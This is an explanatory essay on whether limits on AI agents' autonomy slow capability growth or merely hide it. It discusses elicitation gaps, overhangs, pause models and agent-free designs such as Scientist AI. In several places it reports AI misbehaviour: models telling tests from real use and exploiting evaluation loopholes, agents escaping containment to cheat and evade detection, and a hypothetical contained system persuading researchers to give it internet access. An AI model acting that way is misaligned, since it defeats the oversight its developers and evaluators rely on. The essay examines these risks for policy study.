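# Does restricting AI autonomy slow the growth of capability or only hide it?

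## What is restricted, and what it means for capability to grow

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps with little human supervision. Agents search the web, write and run code, send messages and make purchases. Because an agent can do damage before anyone notices, developers restrict what it may do on its own. They run it inside a sandbox, a computing environment with no route to outside systems. They withhold tools, require a person's approval for risky steps, or stop the work after a set time. Some lawmakers want to go further and forbid AI systems that improve themselves.

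Restrictions of this kind change what people see an AI system do. Whether they also change how fast the underlying ability grows is disputed. If a restriction slows growth, it gives people time to prepare, but if it only hides the ability, the ability keeps growing and can appear all at once when somebody lifts the restriction.

### From language model to agent

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strengths of these connections are called weights, and training adjusts them to improve the output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of such a system into stages, and a restriction can apply to almost any of them.

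In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network. For a language model the exercise is prediction: the network guesses how a passage continues, and the training procedure corrects the weights according to how far off the guess was. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It yields a base model, which has a broad store of information and no particular job. (Researchers also use "base model" more loosely, for any model as it stands before whatever further training they are discussing.)

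The next stage is post-training. In fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and a scoring rule rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. The score may come from human judges or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps before answering, which uses more computing power per answer but substantially improves results in mathematics, code and science.

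At this point the model can still only take in text and put out text. A scaffold, the software around the model, turns it into an agent. The scaffold gives the model the task and a description of the available tools, such as a web browser and a command line. The model outputs a request to use one. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the text that the model reads next, and prompts it for the next step. This loop runs until the model signals that it has finished or has used up its token budget, which is the amount of text it may read and write on one task, measured in word fragments called tokens. Many scaffolds also let the model keep notes, which helps on long tasks.

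The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes most earlier gains in capability to bigger models, more data and more computing power in pretraining. It finds that since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Restrictions on autonomy therefore matter more than they would have a few years earlier, because they take away practice, tools and running time.

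### Three kinds of limit

A run-time limit restricts what a finished model is allowed to do without changing its weights. For example, *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that must ask a person's permission before it goes online, spends money, runs code or starts new copies of itself.

A training limit restricts what a model may practise during training. For example, a developer might train a model only on a fixed body of text and never let it try out tools or act in a live environment. Sharkey and colleagues call this offline training. In online training, the data come from the system's own actions, which may affect the real world.

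A research limit restricts the use of AI in AI research. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, September 2026) described a bill that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, planned to introduce. The bill would ban models that recursively self-improve, meaning they help improve themselves and then use the improvement to do so again. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity.

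Laws tend to combine these limits. Khanna's bill would also require licences to train frontier models, and would set standards for sandboxes and for air gaps, which cut a computer off from outside networks. The sandbox rules are run-time limits. A licence to train becomes a training limit if its conditions restrict what the model may practise. Evidence that one provision slows the growth of capability would be of little use in judging the others, because they work differently. A sandbox leaves the weights unchanged, a ban on practising with tools changes what the model learns, and a ban on self-improvement changes how quickly developers find better methods.

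Run-time limits also vary in severity, and safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are standard sets of test tasks, offer a convenient scale. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) sorts 40 of them by what each lets the model do. The most restrictive benchmarks let the model only write text, as in a collection of text-based games where ethical conduct conflicts with reward. The next level provides a fixed set of tools, and one benchmark at this level supplies 104 artificial ones. The level after that provides open tools, such as a command line where the model can run any code. The least restrictive benchmarks let the model plan over many steps and keep a memory from one interaction to the next.

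Only one of the 40 benchmarks is limited to text. Another 26 supply a fixed set of tools, seven supply open tools, and six allow planning with memory. Of the 40, 34 use sandboxes. Most of what the field knows about agents' safety therefore comes from agents with restricted authority. Li and colleagues warn against generalising from these agents, because a model that is safe when it can only write may become unsafe once it has tools.

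### What a system can do, and what it is seen to do

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) takes up a distinction from the philosophy of action between two senses of "can", a general ability and an ability on a given occasion. "Jian can hit a home run" describes a general ability, while "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch" is about one occasion and is false if Jian has left the bat at home.

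Latent capability, which is close to the general sense of the word, is what a model could do with the best tools, prompts and running budget, plus modest further training, whether or not anyone has seen it do so. Observed capability is what people see the model do under the conditions in force. The difference between the two is called the elicitation gap, where elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do.

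That work can be elaborate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, under which testers fine-tune the model on the ability they are measuring, optimise the prompts, set several copies to work together and connect whatever tools raise performance most. The policy bases the amount of effort on the resources of the people who might misuse the model. The assessors gave it 75% on this point and wanted more detail, including how much computing power goes into the fine-tuning. Such detail matters because testers never measure latent capability directly. They find what a certain amount of effort brings out, and a rival with more money or a better idea may bring out more.

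For this reason, *Frontier Lag* (2026) treats any claim about a model's capability that omits the elicitation method as a claim only about the test set-up. It cites a 2024 observation by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that models that fail a task without tools or scaffolding often succeed with better elicitation. Measurements of the gap under particular restrictions vary widely.

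Sharkey and colleagues offer a finer set of terms for describing what a restriction does. A system's affordances are the resources and opportunities open to it, such as an internet connection. Its absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any imaginable affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do right now, in its present setting. Its reachable capabilities include those and whatever it could do after acquiring further affordances from where it is now. For example, GPT-4 might be unable to add two six-digit numbers unaided, so the sum is outside its contextual capabilities. With a web browser, it could find an online calculator, so the sum is within its reachable capabilities. A trained model in cold storage has the absolute capability to act as a chatbot but no contextual capabilities.

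On these definitions, taking affordances away does not change a system's absolute capability. A run-time limit reduces what the system can do now and, if the limit holds, what it can reach. As an example of a limit that might not hold, Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system whose only link to the world is a terminal through which it talks to researchers. A capable enough system might persuade them to give it internet access, in which case its reachable capabilities were large all along.

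The reverse can happen in offline training. While a model trains on a fixed body of text, it can only predict the next batch, and its contextual and reachable capabilities hardly change, but its absolute capabilities may rise a great deal. A system can therefore become more capable even while it is kept from acting, though which abilities grow this way, and how far, is an empirical question.

Latent capability is somewhat broader than absolute capability, because it includes what a model could do after a modest change to its prompt or a little more fine-tuning. Sharkey and colleagues count a model changed in either way as a different system with different absolute capabilities. Latent capability suits questions of risk better, because anyone who steals or downloads a model can rewrite its prompts and retrain it.

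Capability also differs from the inclination to use it, which Sharkey and colleagues call propensity. GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, usually refused requests for harmful content, but it was able to produce that content and did so when users found the right wording, a so-called jailbreak. Conversely, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) note in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that an aligned system, which they define as one that is trying to behave as its developer intends, may still fail because it lacks the ability.

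A model can therefore do poorly on a test because it lacks the ability, because it lacks a tool, or because it could do the task but did not. The last explanation has become harder to dismiss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

### Slowing and hiding

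The weights of a finished model do not change, so capability grows from one model to the next and as people invent better scaffolds for existing models. A run-time limit on today's model can slow that growth only indirectly, by changing what developers do afterwards. For example, it might leave them with fewer records of agents at work to use in training the next model.

A limit slows growth if latent capability rises more slowly than it would have without the limit. It only hides growth if latent capability rises as fast as before while the elicitation gap widens. It can also do both, slowing the rise of latent capability and widening the gap.

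An example with invented numbers shows how much these outcomes differ. It measures capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%. Suppose the latent time horizon starts at 1 hour and doubles every 5 months. After *t* months it is 2^(*t*/5) hours, or 16 hours at month 20. Now suppose one limit holds the observed horizon at 1 hour and does nothing else, while another lengthens the doubling time to 10 months.

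| Month (all figures invented) | Latent horizon, no limit | Limit that only hides: observed | Limit that only hides: latent | Limit that slows: latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 10 | 4 hours | 1 hour | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| 20 | 16 hours | 1 hour | 16 hours | 4 hours |

The pace is plausible, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months.

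If the limit that only hid growth is lifted at month 20, the visible horizon jumps from 1 hour to 16 as soon as the model gets its tools back. The 15-hour difference is an overhang, meaning latent capability that built up unused. The limit that slowed growth leaves no overhang. If it is lifted at month 20 and the doubling time returns to 5 months, the latent horizon still takes another 10 months to climb from 4 hours to 16, so the delay remains. Growth might instead run faster than before for a while as developers catch up, which would shorten the delay. Under a limit that did both, the visible horizon would be 1 hour, jump to 4 when the limit was lifted, and climb from there.

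At month 20, an outside tester sees a horizon of 1 hour whether the limit only hides capability or also slows its growth. Distinguishing the two cases requires eliciting the latent capability. Even a good measurement of it, say 4 hours, would not establish that the limit had slowed growth unless researchers also had some idea of what capability would have been without the limit. Nobody observes that directly, so researchers have to infer it from comparisons between models, training methods and developers.

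The difference matters most to people who read a low test score as a sign of safety. For example, a regulator might let developers publish the weights of any model with a time horizon under 2 hours. A model that scores 1 hour in a sandbox without tools would pass. If the restriction only hid its ability, the first person to download it and attach a good scaffold would have a system with a 16-hour time horizon, and nobody could recall the weights. Theft or a leak would have the same effect. The score supports only the narrower claim that the model cannot complete longer tasks while it is restricted to the test conditions.

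Better tests reduce the uncertainty but cannot remove it. Sharkey and colleagues point out that observing a system's behaviour can show that it has an ability but can never conclusively show that it lacks one. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that test results often overstate how useful a system is in practice, because tests leave out many of the complications of real work. This is a reason to doubt high scores, but it gives no assurance about what a model tested without tools could do with them.

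At least one bill in the US Congress defines superintelligence by latent ability as well as exhibited ability. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, includes a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human ones across a broad range of tasks. A developer could not escape that definition by withholding tools from a model that would qualify with them. Whether the definition covers a suppressed ability depends on how much work it takes to restore it and what counts as "easily".

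## The case that restriction only hides capability

People who think that limits mostly hide capability believe a suppressed ability takes very little work to restore. They observe that general training builds broad competence, including skills that no developer set out to teach. When GPT-3, an early large language model, came out in 2020, nobody yet knew most of what users would later get it to do. Most limits don't reduce this competence, because they change the model's surroundings and not its weights. Somebody can bring it out later with scaffolds or fine-tuning, which cost little compared with pretraining. Developers rarely do so before moving on, because a better model helps them compete more than a thorough study of the old one. On this view, unused ability builds up from one model to the next, and much of it appears at once when somebody lifts a limit or finds a better way to use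 the model.

If restriction only hides capability, safety policies built on red lines have a flaw. A red line is a level of ability at which the developer must stop or add safeguards, and a model may be well past it before any test shows it.

Nearly every step in the argument is an empirical claim, and the claims it needs depend on the kind of limit. For a run-time limit, proponents must show that the gap it opens is large and easy to close. For a training limit, they must also show either that dangerous ability grows in models that never practise acting, or that a short course of practice afterwards makes up for what the model missed. For a research limit, they must show that developers' other resources, such as computing power, keep growing while the limit is in force and make up for the lost research when it ends.

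### What cheap additions were worth in 2023

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to estimate the cost of bringing out ability in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to use tools, changing its prompts, adding a scaffold or choosing among several of its answers. They ran no experiments and used results from other researchers' papers.

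Those papers used different tests, and ten extra points in mathematics may mean more or less than ten extra points in general knowledge. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted every improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase for the same kind of model to reach the same score without the enhancement. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement raised the score on that test as much as using five times as much training compute would have.

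Toolformer shows how the estimate works. Its developers fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. The model beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20-fold. The table lists this result and three others from the review.

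| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: fine-tuning to use five tools | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Chain of thought: prompting for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| Verification: a fine-tuned copy picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
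| LATS: a scaffold that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times higher |

Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. A group that couldn't afford to train a leading model could therefore still enhance one. The higher running costs matter much less to someone who needs a dangerous result once than to a company serving millions of customers.

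Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure. Toolformer barely improved at translation despite having a translation tool, so a high gain on one test need not carry over to others. Researchers may also pick tests on which their methods do well, and a very high gain may only mean that extra training does little to improve that score. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the chain-of-thought estimate with newer models, they got smaller gains. The measure does not work for many agents, because a language model on its own cannot, for example, operate laboratory equipment however long it trains. The cost estimates also exclude human labour, and one technique used 800,000 human judgements of individual reasoning steps.

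These numbers are out of date, because developers now train step-by-step reasoning and tool use into the models. The review's case for caution has held up better. A test can only use techniques that exist when it is run, so Davidson and colleagues treat any measurement of dangerous capability as a lower bound on what the model could do with later techniques. They also noticed that larger models often gained more from an enhancement than smaller ones, which suggests that the unused capability could grow as models get larger.

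They recommend testing with the best enhancements available and leaving a safety buffer, so that protective measures take effect before a model reaches a concerning level. Their example is a 2023 policy from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Under that policy, a model passed a task if it succeeded one time in ten, and reached a threshold if it passed half the tasks.

### Scaffolds and post-training

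Researchers disagree about whether unused ability has kept building up since then. Those who think so argue that companies put far more effort into the next model than into understanding the last one. They add that being unable to name an untapped use today proves little, because three years ago nobody could name most of today's uses.

Sceptics ask whether any amount of elicitation would bring the best model of 6, 12 or 18 months ago up to the current standard, and they doubt that better scaffolds alone would. METR, which measures how well AI agents perform, worked hard on its own scaffolds, and these beat many commercial ones on its tasks. By the sceptics' account, though, this work helped less than waiting six months for developers to improve their post-training. They also cite results on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults, where they say Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, scored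 67% with only a command line and 74% with a fuller scaffold. In their experience, models often fail because they reason poorly, and a prompt detailed enough to prevent the failure contains much of the human thinking that the task required.

This evidence concerns a scaffolding overhang, meaning latent capability that anybody with access to the model can unlock with better scaffolds, without changing its weights. Unlocking a post-training overhang takes further training, which requires suitable data and either the weights or a fine-tuning service. Even some sceptics accept that a post-training overhang has existed, because reinforcement learning produced models that reasoned much better than their predecessors without a comparable increase in pretraining.

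Whether much hidden capability remains is less clear. One view is that the gap between what models can do and what they show has stayed level or narrowed since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now does most of the elicitation on the tasks that models train on. If so, gaps would persist mainly in messier work where answers can't be checked automatically. For instance, Anthropic had Claude run a small shop and attributed many of Claude's mistakes to missing tools and prompts.

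The argument also depends on what counts as hidden capability. If a developer spends as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, that training has probably built some of the resulting skill rather than only revealed it, and a ban on it would have prevented growth.

The sceptics make a good case that scaffolds contribute less to progress than new models do, at least in programming, where developers have a strong commercial reason to get the most from the models they already have. But they are comparing a decent scaffold with a better one. A model with no tools falls much further short of its best performance, and measurements from 2026 suggest that small running budgets can also hide a good deal of capability. The overhang could therefore be large for a model in a sandbox even if it is modest when the same model runs as an ordinary commercial agent.

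### What happens when a limit ends

In policy debates, people who make this argument warn that lifting a limit could release years of progress in a short time. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) explains why this may be worse than steady growth. Safety researchers learn most from models close to the dangerous ones, and a jump would leave them less time to study those models. Governments and auditors would also miss the chance to adapt to intermediate systems. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

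A jump would also undermine plans that depend on gradual progress. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach, which involves testing safeguards repeatedly as models improve. It assumes that general capability will not leap ahead as long as inputs such as compute and research effort rise gradually. If a limit ended suddenly, those inputs might no longer rise gradually.

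AI Impacts argues that a cap on training compute leads to a jump only if the cap ends suddenly and progress can largely catch up with where it would have been without the cap. Developers might return at once to the old curve, which would erase the delay, or they might resume at the old rate, so that a one-year pause leaves everything a year late. AI Impacts expects an outcome between these extremes.

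Limits on running models come close to only hiding capability. If a government only stops companies from deploying their models, the companies can keep training better ones and learning from the work. The effect of a limit on training or research depends on what else keeps growing in the meantime.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works this out for a pause in capability research while compute continues to grow. The scenario starts when AI has fully automated software engineering. With no pause, it ends 18 months later with AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually all mental work. Compute doubles every 6 months and research speed rises with its square root, so for a given model, research speed doubles every 12 months. If the lab pauses for the first 12 months, a milestone due at month *t* arrives at month

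12 × log₂(2^(*t*/12) + 1).

The earliest milestones therefore come 12 months late. The milestone due at month 6 comes about 9 months late, the one due at month 12 about 7, and the last about 5. The delay shrinks by more than half but does not disappear. A 12-month pause that begins at month 12 leaves less time to recover, so the last milestone comes about 9 months late. If compute also stopped growing during the pause, every later milestone would be 12 months late.

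*Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), by the research group Forethought, argues that a pause could even make later progress faster than it would have been without one. It examines a proposed agreement between the United States and China that would halt software progress around 2030 while compute grew about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought uses the plan designers' estimate that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion, a runaway period of AI improving AI, about five times faster. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, that period would go 25 times faster, so a process that would have taken a year could take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the period would go about 600 times faster, and the same process could take less than a day. Companies could also accumulate techniques during the pause, because they could study algorithms that the agreement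 forbade them to use.

The larger figure is hard to believe because it assumes that compute can replace almost every other input, and more chips would not shorten an experiment that has to run for a week. The direction of the effect is more plausible. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* also finds that pausing gains in software efficiency can raise the maximum speed of a later takeoff, since developers could run more AI researchers from the start. Forethought proposes restricting hardware first and letting software advance slowly, so its objection applies to only one kind of limit.

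Companies can build smaller stockpiles even under a strict pause. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), AI Futures Project, the group behind the US–China plan, considers making companies use all their compute to serve customers. It concedes that companies might generate training data and save it for later, and that engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

Other losses are harder to make up. AI Impacts points out that a very large training run goes better if the developer has already done one a tenth of the size. Better models also bring in revenue, attract staff, produce useful data and speed up research, so a developer without them falls behind in ways that extra chips do not fix.

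There is little historical evidence of full catch-up. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023) reviews several hundred graphs of technical progress for cases where an outside interruption was followed by a rapid return to the old trend. The closest match was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 because of the war, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. The record rose rapidly after a jet-powered car first broke it in 1963, but it did not quite regain the earlier trend.

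One reply posted at AI Impacts is that AI may be different because its bottleneck may be compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not frontier work pauses. Gan's model is built on the same assumption. But AI developers are among the main buyers of the relevant chips, so a long pause would probably slow chip development too.

The same historical review found that bans seldom end suddenly and completely. When American biologists lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, which join genetic material from different organisms, they replaced it with strict guidelines. This is somewhat reassuring about laws that cap training or research, but much less relevant to a run-time limit, which can end without a repeal as soon as somebody steals or publishes the weights.

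## The case that restriction slows capability

People who think restriction slows capability say that autonomy is part of what makes a system dangerous, so a system that cannot act, or has no aims of its own, poses less risk however much it knows. Many also say that autonomy speeds up the growth of capability, because a system that acts gets practice, data and revenue that a passive one does not. These two claims need separate support, since a sandbox could make a model safer today without slowing the development of the next one.

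### Autonomy as part of the danger

In Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes ways to stop anyone from building systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining these properties. Under the proposal, development could continue on systems that don't have all three, such as a program that predicts protein structures very well but does nothing on its own, or a car that drives itself but can't do anything else.

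Aguirre wants governments to ban some work outright, chiefly runaway progress to superintelligence, and to manage the powerful general systems that already exist. Competition makes it very hard for any developer to stop alone, so governments would have to restrain companies and then agree to restrain one another. Developers could get around a purely national ban by moving abroad.

Hardware would enforce the limits. Software costs almost nothing to copy, but the chips that train and run leading models are scarce, expensive and easy to count. Most phones already contain circuits that block unapproved system software, and Aguirre suggests similar features for AI chips. A chip could shut down outside its permitted location. It could also connect only to chips on an approved list, which would cap the size of a cluster. A regulator could limit how fast a model runs. It could also license a small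 amount of computation at a time, so that the model stops if the regulator withholds the next licence.

These controls don't depend on measuring what a model can do, so they still work when its abilities are hidden, whereas a red line can fail. They are also imprecise, because counting a chip's operations does not show whether a developer is training an agent or a weather model. Better algorithms also get more out of the same number of operations, so a fixed cap would slow the growth of capability without stopping it.

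In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) reviewed recent agent products and research and concluded that risks to people rise with the control a user hands over. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond preset constraints, and they prefer semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control. Their argument would hold even if autonomy did not help capability grow.

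*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into affordances (the means to act), goal-directedness and intelligence. A system is goal-directed if it prefers some outcomes in the world to others, as a chess program prefers winning. The paper argues that people could lose control of an AI system only if it had all three, and that removing any one would remove most of the risk.

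On this account, limiting a model's autonomy can hold back dangerous capability even while its knowledge keeps growing. Somebody could later add a property the limit withholds, but some properties are easier to add than others. Connecting a model to the internet takes minutes, whereas lasting goals have to come from training or from a scaffold that keeps restating them.

### How acting could raise ability

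Supporters of limits say autonomy could increase capability in several ways: agents learn from the consequences of their actions, gather their own training data, earn money that pays for computing power, and help build their successors. Limiting autonomy during training would interrupt the learning and data gathering, limiting it at run time would mostly reduce revenue, and limiting it in research would stop the work on successors.

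Gwern makes the fullest argument about learning in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, though most of the essay's examples predate today's large language models. He is responding to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who proposed that advanced AI should work like Google Maps, which displays the best route and lets the driver decide whether to follow it. Gwern argues that agents will beat tools at thinking as well as at acting.

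A learner that chooses its own examples needs far fewer of them, partly because a learner can already predict most of the examples it meets and gains little from those. For example, a learner might have to find a cut-off somewhere between 0 and 1, where each example shows only whether a particular number lies above or below it. If the numbers are picked at random, locating the cut-off to within 0.01 takes roughly 100 examples. If the learner always asks about the middle of the remaining range, it halves the range each time and needs 7. Getting within 0.001 takes roughly 1,000 examples at random and 10 by halving. In general, the number of examples needed for an error of *ε* grows with 1/*ε* when they are random and with log(1/*ε*) when the learner chooses them. Gwern's essay cites this result for a toy problem and reports possible gains of 50% or more for adaptive designs in statistical experiments.

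Letting a learner choose its own actions matters even more where success is rare. A robot needs a long, precise sequence of movements to grip an object, so a data set of random movements would contain almost no successful grips. A robot that can try its best guess, see the result and adjust can still improve. Data from human experts have gaps too. Go players avoid certain hopeless lines of play, so a model that has studied only their games may respond badly when an opponent tries one. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in recorded human games. It then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, exploring positions that never appeared in those records.

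Gwern also offers a short general proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. This compares the best possible systems, but developers have limited budgets. Gwern grants that agents are harder to build, can take much more computing power to train, and need enough data to learn when acting is useless. A tool could therefore still outperform an agent built on the same budget.

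The essay also uses "action" very broadly, to include a network's choice of which part of an input to concentrate on and a training program's choice of how much to adjust the weights at each step. Limits on autonomy do not normally restrict these choices. AlphaGo's games against itself took place inside a computer and affected nobody outside. Much of Gwern's evidence therefore supports letting a system choose its data and practise in simulation, both of which a developer can allow inside a sandbox. This evidence suggests that a training limit would slow the growth of capability if it banned such practice, but it has little bearing on restrictions around a finished model.

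### Why competitors would not hold back

If Gwern is right, withholding agency does hold capability back, and for that reason competitors will not withhold it. The cost is easiest to see where a person must approve each step. Let *h* be the share of the time that the person takes now, and suppose the machine's part of the work becomes *S* times faster. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

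1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*S*).

If human approval takes 10% of the time a job needs and the machine becomes 100 times faster, the whole job gets only about 9 times faster, and approval then takes 92% of the total time. Dropping the approval step would make the job about 12 times faster still. As models improve, an approval rule slows their work by a larger factor, and the temptation to drop it grows.

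Gwern gives examples of people losing their role. In advanced chess, where people play with computer help, they once chose most of the moves themselves. From around 2007, wins came increasingly from human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. When YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning, the lead researcher called the change the site's largest improvement from a single launch in two years.

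Gwern concedes that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist. Bengio and colleagues agree that competition between companies and between countries selects for more autonomous systems. They see global coordination as the only solution, and think it would be easier if safer systems could deliver many of the same benefits. The argument therefore supports limits that bind every serious competitor, because a company that gives up agents while its competitors keep them mainly slows its own progress.

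### Replies from those who favour systems without agency

Some of Gwern's critics reply that tools and agents specialise. They argue that the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence is to train a very large model to predict fixed data, which agents can then use. This described early large language models well. It has become less convincing as post-training has become more important, although post-training still starts from a large predictive model.

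*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a form of advanced AI without a central agent, called Comprehensive AI Services. The Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A large enough collection of services could be as general as any single agent, and some of them could do AI research. In a talk published by Effective Altruism, Drexler said that agents were useful products of this technology but not central to it. If so, a ban on open-ended agents would sacrifice little general ability, but it would also do little to slow the growth of capability, because the research services would continue.

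The most developed alternative is Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues propose. Its world model would generate theories to explain the data, giving more weight to those that are short and fit well. Its inference machine would average over these theories to answer questions with probabilities. An ordinary language model learns to continue text as people would, so it can pick up human aims along with human knowledge. A Scientist AI would instead record a sentence as something somebody wrote and estimate separately whether it is true. It would learn from a fixed data set, get no reward for what happens after it answers, and keep no memory between questions.

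This design addresses part of Gwern's case, because the system can still help choose its data. It would estimate how far each experiment would narrow down the competing theories, then propose informative ones for people to carry out. However, the people in the laboratory would remain a bottleneck, and the system would not get the kind of practice that made AlphaGo superhuman. No one knows whether it could compete with agents. When Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on short theories in particular fields.

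Progress in 2026 has been mainly theoretical. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call a predictor dangerous if, even behind a safety filter, it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. They prove that, under their assumptions,

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

All possible predictors are sorted into bands by how far each departs from the honest answers. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and *C* is a limit on the factor by which training can multiply that share.

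Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In one illustration, a predictor screens a chatbot's messages, and the chatbot can gravely harm 100 users only if the predictor wrongly passes 100 critical messages to each. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. This calculation would not apply if a single hidden aim produced all the errors together, though the theorem itself does not assume independence. They argue that nothing in training would favour such an aim, because training does not reward consequences. Nobody can yet compute *C* or *R* directly. Tests could show that *R* is large but could not by themselves establish that it is small.

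A predictor without goals can still influence events. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that people consult a predictor to act on its answers, so the answers help cause what they describe. If a forecast of a bank run would start one and a forecast of calm would prevent it, either forecast would come true, and choosing between them determines the outcome. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to the software around the predictor, which follows explicit rules that people can audit.

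The project is funded through LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports a further CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. But the 2026 paper gives no finished algorithm for turning raw text into attributed statements, and the whole design depends on that step. Its formal case for accuracy also describes what happens as data and computing power grow without limit, so it does not show how capable the system would be with realistic amounts of either.

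### Building without agency and fencing in an agent

Much of the dispute comes from confusing a system built without agency with an agent that is restricted only at run time. The restricted agent keeps its skills and any aims it has. Earlier proposals for safe question-answering systems tried to contain a finished superintelligence in this way. Bengio and colleagues want to contain the system from the start of training, so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences at all.

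The argument that restriction slows capability is strongest for systems that never learned to act, because removing a restriction does not supply the missing training. It is weakest for contained agents that already know how to act, since containment may only hide their capability. Containment can also fail. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (Bengio, 2026) cites recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to evade detection.

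Somebody could still turn such a system into an agent. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe a scaffold that repeatedly queries the predictor about what an agent would do to reach a goal, carries out the answer and feeds back the result. They propose guarding against this with another copy of the predictor that screens questions and answers, along with security measures and law. The 2026 theorem does not cover the safety of agents built on the predictor.

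Agency might also return without anyone intending it. *Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool asked for the best plan may recommend putting the AI itself to work, because the AI is its owner's most effective resource. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that engineers probably can't keep AI systems docile, because training them to be effective tends to make them behave more like agents.

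*LLMs as a planning overhang* warns that if tools keep getting better at planning while a ban holds agents back, the first agents to arrive will have far better plans to draw on. It considers the opposite policy of speeding up work on agents and slowing down the tools.

This warning is in tension with Gwern's argument. If systems that never act fall far behind those that do, adding a scaffold to one later should produce a mediocre agent, and the limit will have delayed the capability itself. An excellent agent would mean that practice in acting mattered less than Gwern thinks, and that the limit mostly delayed when the ability became visible. Experiments that train models with and without tools offer some evidence on how much of the skill comes from practice.

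## The case that limits are worth having whether or not they slow growth

Another argument for limits is based on the harm they prevent rather than their effect on capability. Causing harm requires both an ability and an opportunity to use it, so a limit that removes opportunities can be worthwhile even while latent capability keeps rising. A model that could break into a power company's computers does no damage if it runs in a sandbox it can't escape, or if only the people defending those computers can use it.

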